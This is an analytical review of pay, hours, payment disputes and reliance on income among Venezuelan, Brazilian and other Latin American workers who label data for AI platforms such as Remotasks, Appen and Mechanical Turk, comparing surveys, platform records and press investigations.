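Workers on Tasksource did protest when the platform ended hourly pay and cut its bonuses. They criticised it on Facebook and reposted messages that company moderators had deleted from the official Discord channel. Some proposed a strike, which one of them believed had worked in the Philippines, but it never happened. Posada attributes this to how heavily workers depended on the platform. The difference from Microworkers may have to do with the pay system. One company had just cut the same bonuses for everyone on Tasksource, while workers on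 Microworkers dealt with many clients and had no single event to protest against.

Complaining openly was also risky. Mario told Posada that Tasksource had failed to count seven or eight hours of night work. In the morning he contacted the moderators, who told him to wait for a solution. By seven that evening, they had removed him from the group.

### Were the workers resourceful or exploited?

Posada borrows the term "extractivism" from Latin American research on mining and other industries that drain wealth and resources from poorer regions to benefit richer ones. This is the central argument of his book, and he summarises it in a short paper for a 2025 conference panel, *Digital Labor desde Latin America* (Grohmann, Hidalgo Cordero and colleagues, 2025). In his view, platforms move into a country in crisis, attract workers with bonuses or hourly pay, and cut these once enough people have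 joined. They did this first in the Philippines, then in Venezuela and later in Kenya.

Pay fell on two platforms while the work continued, so the fall was not just one company's mistake. María and Rogelio could still find tasks on Hive, but at lower rates. Cecilia, a medical student, and her family at first made up to $60 a week on Tasksource, but less than $50 after the cuts.

The evidence for a repeated cycle across countries is weaker. Posada analysed web traffic to 14 platforms and found that visits rose and then fell in one country after another. But he dates the traffic data to 2017–2020 and the Venezuelan peak to 2021, which those data cannot cover. A fall in visits also has several possible causes. Posada notes that Venezuela lifted its pandemic restrictions and its economy recovered somewhat, which gave people other ways to earn money.

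It is also unclear why the platforms cut pay. Tasksource blamed workers for logging hours they had not worked, while workers accused it of recording too few hours. Clients may have needed less labelling or offered less for it. Showing that the platforms kept a larger share would require knowing what clients paid them, which the interviewed workers could not have known.

Solid evidence also supports the case for workers' agency. Thousands of people joined groups, wrote guides and found brokers they could trust, with hardly any help from the platforms. This let them earn more and lose less of their pay before they could spend it. Some also had good reasons to prefer the work. Juan, who had worked up to 14 hours a day on a farm in Colombia, could now stay at home, set the hours and spend time with family.

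But none of these tactics is known to have raised what a platform paid for a task. Some only changed who got the work. Workers with bots get the tasks that are available for only a few seconds, but the total number of tasks stays the same. Other tactics saved the platforms money, since a company whose workers translate the instructions for free has less reason to hire a translator. The Spanish guides are therefore good evidence for both interpretations.

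The two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests. Workers had some control over how they found tasks, divided them and turned their pay into food, while platforms set the rates and could close an account without explanation. On pay, Posada's emphasis seems more accurate, because workers' ingenuity did not stop the 2021 cuts.

The most effective response to those pay cuts was to leave, but not everyone could. Cecilia found other opportunities and stopped working for Tasksource. Many of those who stayed on at the lower pay were ill, cared for someone at home or had lost their former jobs in the crisis.

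## What platform records of hours and payments show

Researchers can use platform records to check some of what workers report in surveys. The records do not rely on memory, but they cover only the time that one platform counts. Someone who works 30 hours a week on one site and 10 on another appears in the first site's records as working 30 hours, or fewer if the site's timer missed some of them.

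Platforms usually keep these data confidential, as Posada found. Remotasks Plus Venezuela, a programme that paid data workers by the hour, is an exception.

### An hourly wage for Venezuelans

Scale AI, an American company that sells labelled data to AI developers, launched the platform Remotasks in 2017 to find cheap contractors. According to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), the company started recruiting heavily in Venezuela in 2019 to staff its most labour-intensive projects, labelling the three-dimensional laser scans that self-driving cars use. From March 2020 to April 2021, it ran Remotasks Plus Venezuela, an invitation-only programme that offered training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses.

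An hourly wage shifts the cost of a slow task from the worker to the platform. If a scan takes 40 minutes instead of 20, a pieceworker's hourly earnings halve, while an hourly worker's stay the same and the platform pays twice as much for the scan. The platform therefore has a strong reason to monitor how long tasks take.

In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro analyse data that Remotasks supplied on every participant's hours, quality scores, bonuses and payments. They also interviewed former participants. The data cover everyone in the programme, so the results do not depend on who chose to answer a questionnaire. Their conference abstract gives the main patterns but not the number of participants, the hourly wage or the exact distribution of hours.

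Scale told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that workers in Venezuela averaged a little more than 90 cents an hour. Remotasks Plus had closed a year earlier, so this figure is not what that programme paid. Private employees in Caracas commerce and services averaged $117 a month in the first half of 2022, or about 68 cents an hour for a 40-hour week. Scale's figure is about a third higher, but if it left out unpaid time, and a quarter of all working time was unpaid, data workers earned about the same per hour as those employees.

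### A few people did most of the work

The programme's workforce grew steadily through 2020, and data work went from a side job to the main source of income for many participants. Posada and colleagues also found that participation became more uneven, with a few people doing most of the work and the majority putting in limited time.

If two people each work 50 hours a week and eight each work 5, for example, the first two do 71% of the work. They are also the most likely to see a questionnaire posted on the platform.

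*Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) surveyed workers in ten countries about how long they spent on the platform CrowdFlower. In the second wave, 19.5% of Venezuelan respondents reported more than 40 hours a week, up from 9.6% in the first. If participation on CrowdFlower was as uneven as on Remotasks Plus, the share among all Venezuelans with an account was probably much lower. Both the survey and the Remotasks data indicate that some people did this work full-time.

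When platform records show 60 hours of work in a week on one account, one person may have done it all, or several relatives may have taken turns. Members of the Venezuelan family who worked for Hive and Remotasks took turns at their computers in this way. Posada suggests that even the platforms do not know how many people work for them.

### Bonuses had little to do with measured quality

The researchers found that bonuses correlated only weakly with performance and that Remotasks had unclear criteria for awarding bonuses, imposing sanctions and adding hours to workers' totals.

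The researchers consider the quality scores unreliable, so the weak correlation does not prove that the platform handed out bonuses arbitrarily. If a score depends largely on which reviewer checks the work, bonuses for careful work will seem almost random. Bonuses may also have rewarded something other than quality. On Tasksource, the platform in Posada's interviews that also paid by the hour, bonuses went to people who took on complex tasks such as labelling 3D images. If this platform did the same, workers could earn bonuses for difficult tasks even when their quality scores were low.

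In each case, participants who could not tell what earned a bonus could not count on getting one by working more carefully.

### Hours and payments missing from the records

A few months after the programme began, Remotasks stopped paying for more than 60 hours a week, according to MIT Technology Review. At a hypothetical wage of $1 an hour, someone who worked 70 hours would earn $60, or about 86 cents an hour. If the platform recorded only payable hours, its data would show 60 hours at $1 an hour.

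Workers also said that Remotasks undercounted their hours. Checking this would require an independent log, such as a timer on the worker's computer, because Remotasks' own data contains the disputed count.

Workers on Tasksource, a platform that Posada does not identify, made the same complaint. Its hourly programme resembled Remotasks Plus so closely that both sets of complaints may be about the same programme.

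A payment in the platform's records is good evidence that the platform considered the money paid, but weaker evidence that the worker received it, or when. Many workers told MIT Technology Review that they never received their final payout, while Scale said its records showed no outstanding payments from the programme. One worker had screenshots of an eight-month dispute that customer service marked as resolved without paying her. Others waited weeks or months for their money.

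### Did hourly pay make the work more secure?

The researchers conclude that hourly wages alone do not make platform data work less precarious. In their view, Remotasks used Venezuela's crisis to attract more workers than it needed, and the threat of replacement kept wages down. Paying for time instead of quality could also encourage slow work, since someone who finishes early may earn less.

The case shows that an hourly wage can still leave workers insecure. Participants earned one, but Remotasks could cap their hours, cut their bonuses, suspend them and close the programme.

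It is much weaker evidence that hourly pay did not help at all. Testing that would require comparing participants with similar people doing piecework on Remotasks, or following the same people before, during and after the programme. Some evidence suggests that hourly pay did help. Many participants made the work their main source of income, and in Brazil, people on hourly projects for Appen and TELUS had a better idea of next week's pay than people waiting for microtasks.

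The growth in 2020 is hard to interpret because pandemic lockdowns began within weeks of the launch. People may have joined because of the hourly wage, because they had lost other work, or for both reasons.

Posada and colleagues name worsening conditions as one reason for the fall in participation in 2021, and Scale had cut bonuses at the start of that year. A recovering job market is a less likely cause, since Posada, in a paper for the panel by Grohmann and colleagues, dates the easing of pandemic restrictions to later in 2021, after the programme had closed. In the same paper, Posada writes that hourly pay on Tasksource ended shortly after Christmas. If Tasksource was Remotasks, some people may have left because they had already lost their hourly wage.

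Remotasks also decided whom to invite and whom to suspend, so some workers who disappeared from the data may not have chosen to leave. Scale later offered the programme in other countries, and comparable data from those countries would help separate the effects of hourly pay from those of Venezuela's crisis.

### An independent log from Mechanical Turk

Hara and colleagues used a browser extension to record working time without relying on Amazon's count. It logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers between September 2014 and January 2017. The data are old and do not identify workers' countries, so they cannot be used to work out what Latin Americans earned, but they show how much an hourly rate can change depending on how working time is defined.

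By the simplest method, the median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The researchers also calculated medians for individual tasks or blocks of work:

| Time counted | Median per worker | Median per task or block of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, from acceptance to submission or return | $1.77 | $2.54 |
| Overlapping tasks merged into one block | $2.11 | $3.18 |
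| Overlaps merged, and gaps of up to a minute included | $1.99 | $1.77 |

Merging the overlaps raises the median worker's pay, and including the short gaps then lowers it from $2.11 to $1.99, or about 6%.

Most of the fall from $3.18 to $1.77 per block comes from regrouping the tasks. Including the gaps between tasks joined 2.56 million blocks into about 635,000 longer ones, so the two medians describe different kinds of block. Total working time rose by less than 5%, from 98,427 to 103,030 hours, so the group's total pay per hour also fell by less than 5%.

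The median worker's rate is $1.77, and the median block's rate is $3.18. Because one is a median across workers and the other a median across blocks, the difference between them does not measure how much unpaid work lowers pay, although the paper's introduction states that the median would rise from $1.77 to $3.18 without unpaid work.

### Abandoned tasks and rejected tasks

Hara and colleagues conclude that workers lost the most time to tasks they accepted and then returned unfinished. The log records 45,778 hours for these tasks and 98,202 hours for submitted ones, about 144,000 hours in total. Merging overlaps reduces the total to 98,427 hours, so about 45,500 of the logged hours duplicated time already counted for another task.

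The published totals do not show how much time workers lost to returned tasks, because the logged times of different tasks can overlap. If a worker reserves two tasks at noon, finishes the first at one o'clock and returns the second without having looked at it, the log records an hour for each, though she lost no time on the second. If most returned tasks were like this, workers lost very little time to them. If the overlaps were mostly between submitted tasks, returned tasks could have taken up nearly half of all working time.

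Rejections took little time by comparison. Clients rejected 0.6% of tasks with a known outcome, and those tasks accounted for 0.7% of the hours. Even if Brazilian workers lost as little time to rejections, their complaints could still be serious, because a low acceptance rate can shut a worker out of better tasks and fear of rejection may lead some people to return tasks.

Pay varied widely by type of task. Median pay was $1.13 an hour for transcribing images and $10.30 for evaluating videos. Mechanical Turk's overall median would therefore be a poor estimate of pay on a platform that mostly offered one kind of labelling, even for the same years.

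### Which way the Latin American surveys may err

Surveys that leave out unpaid time probably overstate hourly pay. The Brazilian respondents made $1.67 per paid hour. If short unpaid gaps reduced that by 6%, as they did for the median worker on Mechanical Turk, the respondents still made about $1.58 an hour, more than the minimum wage of $1.33.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an estimate of 7.8 unpaid hours for every 14.8 paid ones, which would reduce $1.67 an hour to about $1.09. Whether Brazilians earned more than the minimum wage therefore depends mostly on how much time they spent on the long waits and searches that the Mechanical Turk calculation excludes.

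Errors in reported paid hours could make the estimated hourly rate too high or too low. If respondents who reported 15.5 paid hours a week actually worked 12, they earned more per hour than the survey suggests. Late payments and bonuses also make income hard to remember. *Becoming the Super Turker* (2020), an experiment on Mechanical Turk, addressed this by taking workers' daily income, including bonuses, from their account pages. The researchers waited three days after the experiment ended so that slow clients could pay. That would have been far too short for workers on Remotasks Plus who waited months for payment.

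Participation on Remotasks Plus was uneven, which makes it more likely that questionnaires overstate the typical account holder's monthly income and reliance on the work. Earnings in the Mechanical Turk logs were also very uneven. Workers earned an average of $95.96 while using the extension, about eight times the median of $11.90. In the Spanish-language sample of the three-country questionnaire, average monthly earnings were a little over three times the median. The questionnaire may therefore have missed many people who barely worked, although its figures are monthly and the Mechanical Turk totals cover however long each person used the extension.

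One platform's payment records err in the other direction for people who work on several sites, as most of the Brazilian respondents had done.

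## Reports by journalists and by workers themselves

Journalists and data workers have published internal documents, contract terms and the stories of named people, which questionnaires and payment logs do not contain. Their reports are also more recent, as most of the survey figures date from 2020 to 2023, while press coverage continues into 2026.

These reports can show that something happened but not how often. A reporter will probably write about a worker whom a platform never paid, but is less likely to write about one who gets paid on time every month.

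Figures also change when one publication repeats another. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Underpaid Brazilian Workers Train AI* (2024) reports average microtask pay of $1.90 an hour in Brazil, citing a university study. The study appears to be the Brazilian part of the three-country questionnaire, whose published report gives $1.80. In *Latin America*, Botero Castro, López Molina and Sanabria Restrepo (2023) attribute a figure of about $2 an hour to an MIT Technology Review investigation, but the magazine's article on Venezuela gives a little more than 90 cents.

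### Appen's rules and pay in Brazil

In 2024 The Intercept Brasil, an investigative news site, obtained dozens of internal documents about Appen and similar companies. The full article is available in English from the Pulitzer Center as *How the artificial intelligence industry profits from an unprotected digital working class*.

Appen's terms barred workers from discussing confidential information in any group outside the company's own channels. Workers could not instruct one another, or reveal even a project's name to anyone who had not signed a confidentiality agreement. They had to work at home on an encrypted connection, and Appen advised them to use headphones and a screen protector. Breaking the rules could lead to permanent removal or legal action. At OneForma, if a client's information became public, only the worker was liable.

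Companies that handle private data have good reasons for some of these rules. But Appen's workers were not supposed to ask each other for help, and some who contacted the company got no reply. Most joined secret support groups anyway, so the documents show what the rules were but not how strictly Appen enforced them. Appen, OneForma and TELUS did not answer The Intercept's questions.

Tasks included transcribing audio, moderating posts, checking facts and buying products. Appen offered $20 for ten videos of workers, for example dancing, or of children. This was far more than the few cents most microtasks pay, but the order did not specify how the client would use the videos. Another article in the series, The Intercept Brasil's *Subterranean Moderators*, reports that a project for Meta paid Brazilians less than a dollar for fact-checking on subjects such as floods and violence. Workers had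 so little guidance that their classifications were inconsistent.

The most detailed pay figures come from a project to rate adverts for Meta. Appen promised $3.50 an hour, and workers had to rate at least 40 adverts an hour. Marcia, who joined after a month of trying to pass the test, said she worked about three hours on an average day and got paid for a little over one. That is about $1.20 for each hour she worked, less than Brazil's 2023 minimum wage of $1.33 an hour.

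The job description promised six hours a day or 20 hours a week, for a total of $700 a month. But at $3.50 an hour, 20 hours a week comes to about $303 a month, and earning $700 would take 46 hours a week. Nobody in the workers' groups made $700.

Lílian, who had left a formal job to look after her daughter, worked six days a week and made about R$1,400 ($250) in a good month, close to the minimum wage. If she earned all of it at $3.50 an hour, she was paid for about 16 hours a week, similar to the average for Brazilians who answered the questionnaire.

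Her income was also insecure. She received a score of 60% after usually getting 100%, and three bad scores meant suspension. She complained and got no reply. Then she could not log in, although she was still owed $138. Other workers told her to reinstall the project's virtual private network, which solved the problem, though Appen's rules discouraged this kind of support. She also reported working for two hours on a day when the platform recorded six minutes.

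Viana Braz collaborated on the investigation, so it is not fully independent of the academic research. The documents are new evidence, though, and Lílian's and Marcia's accounts support the earlier complaints about disputed hours.

Workers who want to sue face another obstacle because they, the platform and the client may each be in a different country. Renan Kalil, an attorney at Brazil's labour prosecution service, told the reporters that the service had trouble even contacting companies with no legal representative in Brazil.

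### Venezuela in 2022

Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández investigated data labelling in Venezuela for MIT Technology Review. They interviewed workers on Remotasks and Appen and tested Remotasks themselves. Hernández, who was based in Venezuela, completed a tutorial and 20 tasks in two hours and earned 11 cents. At a cent per task, she should have earned 20 cents, and they do not explain the difference in the article.

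She made 5.5 cents an hour, far below the average of about 90 cents that Scale AI gave for workers in Venezuela. Both figures may be right, because a beginner spends time on training and reads every instruction for the first time. Her test is therefore a poor guide to what experienced workers earned, though it may help explain why many people try a platform once and leave.

Some Venezuelans earned far more at first. Allan González told Botero Castro and colleagues that he worked for the platform Spare5 for a year and a half from 2019, labelling streets for self-driving cars. Each task paid 50 cents to $1, but he got nothing if he exceeded its time limit of 5 to 20 minutes. He said he could make $30 in a day, which was then a typical monthly salary in Venezuela. That would take 30 to 60 tasks, which was possible if most were short, but 60 tasks of 20 minutes each would take 20 hours.

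Appen defended its pay to MIT Technology Review by saying it was above the local minimum wage, and Scale later gave Rojas (2025) a similar defence for *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, a report for the news agency AFP. In Venezuela, pay above the minimum wage could still be very low. By 2023 the legal minimum was worth about 2 cents an hour, so even 5.5 cents an hour would have been more than twice as much.

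At the time, Appen divided its accounts into four levels, and workers had to complete tasks on the lower two before they could get work on the higher two. When the lower-level tasks nearly disappeared, newcomers could not move up. Some bought higher-level accounts, which broke the rules and put the accounts at risk of closure. Appen said it had since moved away from this system.

Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who had moved to Colombia, lost access to her Appen account after an email accused her of giving "dishonest answers". When she appealed, customer service confirmed that this was an administrative error, but it took her months of messages to get the account back. The reporters read the correspondence, so her case is better supported than most complaints about suspensions. Appen said it received thousands of requests a day and was trying to respond faster.

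Ricardo Huggines said Remotasks removed him from its hourly programme for speaking out about lower pay and heavier workloads. Scale replied that it could remove people for consistently poor work, fraud or spam, but did not address his case.

### Workers who research their own workplaces

The Data Workers' Inquiry is an international project in which data workers choose a question about their own work, investigate it with colleagues and publish the result. They also choose the format, such as a report, comic or film.

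*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project engaged 25 workers from ten countries, including Venezuela and Brazil, between 2023 and 2025. Each spent 50 to 70 hours on it over two to three months and earned €35 an hour, about what an entry-level academic researcher earns in Germany. At that rate, three hours of research paid roughly what the average Brazilian questionnaire respondent earned from platforms in a month. The workers received an adviser, training in research methods and a budget to pay interviewees. Local lawyers checked each work before publication.

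The project's organisers recruited through contacts they had built up over years. Participants had to be data workers who were already involved in organising other workers. This requirement was mainly for safety, since workers with organising experience are more likely to know the risks of speaking publicly. But it also selected people who had already decided that something was wrong. The organisers state that the research should support workers' campaigns, though not every participant shared their politics.

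Three of the contributions concern Latin American platform workers. In *The Impact of Gift Card Payments on MTurk Workers*, Chávez (2024) writes from Venezuela after nearly ten years on Mechanical Turk, during which Amazon had paid only in credit for its website. In April and May 2024, Chávez interviewed seven workers from seven countries, including Venezuela and Brazil, who were being paid or had been paid in this way. Turning the credit into usable money cost them a large part of their earnings and took so much effort that it was almost a second job.

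Brazilians had made the same complaint in 2019, so the problem lasted at least five years for some workers. They wanted to choose between gift cards and a bank transfer. Chávez was also grateful for the work, which had helped during Venezuela's economic crisis.

Fuentes, the worker whom Appen had suspended by mistake, made an animated film, *Life of a Latin American Data Worker* (Fuentes, 2024). It presents three problems that she and other workers had agreed on: too little work, no set hours and low pay for most tasks. Tasks arrived at random, and sometimes none came for weeks, so people who depended on platforms had to be available full-time. Fuentes was the only member of her online groups to join the project formally, but she consulted the others throughout. They decided not to name platforms or clients, although her introduction to the film names Appen.

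The Brazilian contributor, who uses the name Ruba, took up platform work after losing a job in the pandemic. In *Artificial AI* (Ruba, 2024), a video about false promises of autonomy, Ruba complains of the imposed pace, frequent rejections and the lack of any way to contact clients. Ruba finally lost patience after reading that the contracts made the worker legally responsible for the data. This is consistent with the OneForma terms that The Intercept obtained.

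These contributions describe how pay and waiting affect people's lives. The workers who wrote them know the work far better than a visiting reporter does, and Chávez and Fuentes each had about a decade of experience. Because they come from experienced workers, the contributions include little about people who tried a platform for a week and gave up.

### One worker's earnings over several years

Fuentes appears in at least four publications about Venezuelan data workers: her own film, articles by MIT Technology Review and AFP, and *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* on the news site Rest of World. Readers could easily mistake these for four separate cases. She had lived in Colombia since 2019, so her circumstances differed from those of people still in Venezuela.

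Her repeated appearances are useful in another way, because none of the surveys followed workers over several years.

| Period | What she reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Student in Venezuela | $10 to $15 a week, alongside her thesis | MIT Technology Review |
| After moving to Colombia in 2019 | About $70 a week on average in a good period, working full-time | MIT Technology Review |
| 2022 | $6 to $8 in some weeks, but occasionally $300 in a few hours | MIT Technology Review |
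| 2024 | Tasks sometimes absent for weeks | Fuentes |
| 2025 | 5 to 25 cents a task, on five platforms | Rojas |

The work became less regular, but it is unclear how much her total income fell. At 5 to 25 cents per task, she would have needed to complete 280 to 1,400 tasks to earn $70 in a week. She also told Rojas that one company had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after it updated its payroll software. That would have been about $69 a week from one company, so some of her work would still have paid as well as it had in the good period. She could not name the company because she had signed a confidentiality agreement.

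In 2022, good tasks were available for only seconds. Fuentes missed one worth $100 while out for a walk, and then walked only on weekends. She used a browser extension that sounded an alarm when a task appeared, and kept the volume high at night. Waiting for tasks would lower her effective hourly earnings, but nobody recorded the hours.

### Advertised pay for newer AI training work

Companies that build chatbots also pay people to write questions, compare answers and correct mistakes in subjects such as programming or biology. The business magazine Ekos Negocios reported in 2026 that pay for training and reviewing AI data could reach about $20 an hour in Argentina. It put the rate at around $15 in Brazil and Mexico and $10 in Colombia, and gave no figure for Venezuela.

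The magazine credits Bloomberg Línea, a business news service, and cites Outlier, a Scale AI platform for chatbot training, for the number of people doing such work. It gives no survey, payment record or advert as the source of the hourly rates. The phrase "could reach" suggests that the Argentine figure is an upper limit, and the rates look more like what platforms offer than what workers received. The tasks, as described, could include both simple labelling and expert review.

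DignifAI is a data-labelling company that mainly employs Venezuelan migrants and people who have returned to Colombia from Venezuela. In 2023, one of its managers told Botero Castro and colleagues that it paid $2 to $20 an hour depending on the task. The $20 upper limit doesn't show typical pay, because most workers could have earned $2 an hour.

Outlier's *The Coding Program Built for LatAm's Best Software Engineers* (2026) advertises even higher rates of up to $34 an hour, or $50 according to one line of the advert. The program is open to applicants from all three countries. Applicants should ideally have a computer science degree from a "selective institution", professional programming experience and fluent English, and must pass a screening and a technical assessment. Lower rates apply during initial training and project overtime.

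AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board covering many platforms, calculated a median of $50 an hour from 3,262 advertised rates on December 5, 2026. The figure is worldwide, and only 18% of the jobs were open to people anywhere in the world. The median counts each advertised rate equally, regardless of how much work the job leads to, if any.

If Argentines really received $20 an hour, they would earn the $83 monthly average from the three-country questionnaire in just over four hours. Brazilians paid $15 an hour would earn their monthly average of $112 in about seven and a half hours. The newer work could make a large difference to people who get it regularly, but none of these sources reports what anyone in Argentina, Brazil or Venezuela earned from it in a month.

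Newer tasks do not always pay more. Fuentes earned 5 to 25 cents per task for judging whether images were AI-generated and solving maths problems, according to Rest of World. The low rates of 2020 to 2023 therefore probably still apply to much ordinary microtask work, though the recent evidence comes mostly from her. Those rates are a poor guide to what a programmer would earn on Outlier.

### Getting the work and keeping it

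A degree alone is unlikely to be enough to get the better-paid work. The Outlier advert is for people with both a degree and good English. Most Venezuelans who answered the questionnaire had a degree, but few of Posada's interviewees knew English well.

Even people who pass the tests may have no work. The Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) examines Mindrift, a subsidiary of Toloka that recruits "AI tutors". Workers said they sometimes waited weeks or months for a task after being accepted. Reporters counted more than 5,770 Mindrift job adverts in 62 countries between March and July 2025, with only 238 different titles. Mindrift replied that the supply of tasks varied and that it needed a large pool of workers because people typically worked only a few hours a week.

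The number of hours workers get matters as much as the hourly rate. Someone who gets one hour a week at $15 makes $65 a month, much less than the $112 average for microtask workers in Brazil.

The workers in the Mindrift article were African, so the article is only indirect evidence for Latin America. *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* (October 2026), in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, describes work on Outlier but is based on a study of 35 Europeans. *Los trabajos que trae la inteligencia artificial* (Vizzón, 2026), on the Argentine news site Cenital, reports that AI has brought more insecure work and a new kind of job, teaching robots to move like people.

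Recent evidence on account closures has the same gap. A Nigerian worker spent nearly three months on Mindrift's tests and waited another month for her first task. Six months after she joined, the company blocked her account, which held about $140, for breaking a rule that it would not identify. Lílian could have lost nearly as much when she was unable to log in to Appen in early 2024, but she regained access.

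## Pay, hours and reliance compared with the United States and Europe

In 2017, microtask workers in North America earned two to three and a half times as much per hour as those in Latin America. Reliance on this income differed less than pay did, except in Venezuela. About a third of questionnaire respondents in Argentina and Brazil relied mainly on data work for their income, as did somewhat under a third in France.

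The two largest studies that used the same questions in several countries rely on answers from 2015 to 2017, so they are a baseline for later research but a poor guide to pay in 2026.

### The ILO's survey of 2017

Between February and May 2017, Berg and colleagues surveyed workers on five English-language platforms: Mechanical Turk, CrowdFlower, Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific, where most tasks are surveys for researchers. They received 2,350 responses. The ILO's figure of 3,500 workers in 75 countries also includes 1,167 responses from a 2015 round.

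Respondents in 2017 averaged $4.43 for each hour of paid work. Including unpaid time, they averaged $3.31 an hour, with a median of $2.16. In a typical week they did 18.6 hours of paid work and 6.2 hours of unpaid work, or 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour.

Including unpaid time, workers averaged $4.70 an hour in North America and $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, a region that includes Serbia and Russia as well as Germany and the United Kingdom. The report gives no separate average for Latin America, but pay in the other regions ranged from $1.33 in Africa to $2.22 in Asia and the Pacific, so the Latin American average was between those two figures.

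That average would be a poor guide to pay in Argentina in any case, because only 4 of the 2,350 respondents lived there. Latin America and the Caribbean had 147 respondents in total, including 71 in Venezuela and 45 in Brazil. The researchers used even fewer responses to calculate hourly rates, because they left out extreme and inconsistent answers.

The Latin Americans also came mostly from one badly paid platform. This table shows average hourly pay on each platform, including unpaid time, and how many respondents from each region the researchers found there:

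| Platform | Average hourly pay | North Americans | Latin Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | $6.54 for Americans, $2.53 for Indians | 233 | 1 |
| Prolific | $4.26 | 205 | 1 |
| Clickworker | $3.19 | 78 | 12 |
| Microworkers | $2.15 | 175 | 15 |
| CrowdFlower | $1.95 | 47 | 118 |

Four fifths of the Latin Americans came from CrowdFlower, while nearly three fifths of the North Americans came from Mechanical Turk or Prolific. If everyone had earned the average for their platform (about $4.56 on Mechanical Turk for Americans and Indians together), North Americans would have averaged about $3.60 and Latin Americans about $2.10. That $1.50 difference is roughly half of the actual gap. The other half arose because people from different regions earned different amounts on the same platforms.

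Only 8% of respondents regularly did tasks associated with training AI, whereas 65% answered surveys or took part in experiments. The ILO's pay rates therefore cover microtasks in general, and labelling may have paid more or less.

### Which figure to compare with Brazil's $1.80

*Microwork in Brazil*, by Viana Braz and colleagues, compares the Brazilian average of $1.80 an hour with the ILO's $4.43, which it calls a worldwide average in one place and an average for developing countries in another. The $4.43 is the worldwide average, and it leaves out unpaid time. Nearly a third of the ILO's respondents lived in the United States or Canada, and Americans on Mechanical Turk, who averaged $8.51 per paid hour, raised the figure considerably.

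By this comparison, the $1.80 per paid hour that Brazilians earned in 2023 was 41% of the average for microtask workers in 2017. But the Brazilians all worked on Microworkers, where the 2017 average was $3.00 and the median was $1.60. They earned 60% of that platform's 2017 average and slightly more than its median.

The Brazilian rate also appears to cover only paid time. If Brazilians spent 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, they worked 80 minutes for $1.80, or $1.35 an hour. The comparable ILO figure is $3.31, and Brazilians still earned 41% of it because the same correction lowers both rates.

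The corrected rate is almost exactly Brazil's minimum wage of $1.33. The same correction applied to $1.67, the hourly rate implied by the workers' monthly pay and weekly hours, gives $1.25, slightly below the minimum.

Unpaid time varied between platforms, from 14 minutes per paid hour on Prolific to 27 on Clickworker. On Microworkers, it lowered average pay by 28%, and the same cut would leave the Brazilians with about $1.29 an hour. In the ILO survey, counting unpaid time lowers the hourly rate by a quarter, from $4.43 to $3.31. The World Economic Forum's summary of the survey, *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How*, gives the unpaid time as 20 minutes "every hour". Taken literally, that would be a third of all working time and would reduce the Brazilian rate to $1.20, but the ILO's rates do not support this reading.

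### Hours in Brazil, Venezuela and richer countries

Brazilian respondents in 2023 reported 15.5 hours of paid work a week, about three hours fewer than the ILO's worldwide average. They were also slightly less likely to work seven days a week (31.9% against 36%).

Hours varied far more between platforms than this. In the ILO survey, respondents spent 36.8 hours a week on CrowdFlower and 4.5 on Prolific. Americans on Mechanical Turk averaged 32.8 hours, so long hours were not limited to poorer countries.

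*Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* allows a better comparison between individual countries, because the researchers used one platform, CrowdFlower, and collected the same number of answers in each country. They surveyed workers in ten countries in October and November 2016 and again in June and July 2017. Each time, they collected 900 answers per country, split equally between office hours, evenings and weekends.

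Of 18,000 answers, 11,946 passed the attention checks. The researchers discarded about 44% of answers from Brazil and 37% from Venezuela, but only 17% from the United States. The questionnaire was in English, so some Brazilians and Venezuelans may have failed because they misunderstood a question. About 500 Brazilians and 560 Venezuelans still remained in each round, several times as many as in the ILO survey.

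The United States, Germany and Spain had the largest shares of people who spent less than an hour a week on CrowdFlower. Venezuela had the largest share who spent more than 40 hours. That share doubled between the two rounds, to 19.5%, which the researchers attribute to Venezuela's worsening economy.

### Who relied on the income

In the same survey, the share of Venezuelans whose primary income came from CrowdFlower rose from 29% to 41.5%, and the share who spent the money on basic living expenses rose from 52.4% to 62.4%. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce changes this large in samples of this size.

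The second group of Venezuelans was also younger, however, and fewer of them had a full-time job (23%, down from 28%). Both rounds included whoever accepted the task, so they don't show how particular workers' lives changed. Some people may have come to depend on CrowdFlower because they had lost other income, and new workers who had never had other income may have joined.

In Brazil, the share who relied mainly on CrowdFlower rose from 11.1% to 15.9%. This is a much weaker result, since random samples of 500 could differ by nearly that much by chance. But it fits with the other answers, as the share of Brazilians with a full-time job fell from 59.5% to 46.2% and the unemployed share rose from 13.1% to 21.6%.

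Even after this rise, Brazilians relied on CrowdFlower about as much as Americans, Germans and Spaniards did. Workers in these four countries were among the most likely to spend their earnings from it on hobbies, holidays and other leisure, and Venezuelans were the least likely.

More than 40% of the American workers used the income for basic expenses, and they had the highest unemployment of the ten countries. German workers were the least likely to spend the money on necessities, followed by Spaniards.

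*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* compares data workers in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France. The French evidence is the oldest. Starting in 2018, the researchers collected 909 questionnaires and 90 interviews, mostly with workers, through Foule Factory, which recruits only people living in France. The Venezuelan and Brazilian answers come from the three-country questionnaire.

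More than two thirds of the French respondents used data work to supplement another income, usually from a salaried job. As in Brazil, most workers were women, many of them with children. The women's salaried jobs were more often part-time than the men's. More than one in five workers lived below the poverty line, although platforms advertised the work as a leisurely way to make extra money.

The study describes data work as a main occupation for broad sections of the population in Venezuela, and as a supplement for disadvantaged groups in Brazil and France. The figures on reliance support this grouping. Three quarters of Venezuelan workers depend mainly on data work, compared with about a third or less in the other countries. The study gives no hourly pay for the four countries, so it cannot show whether French workers earned more for the same tasks.

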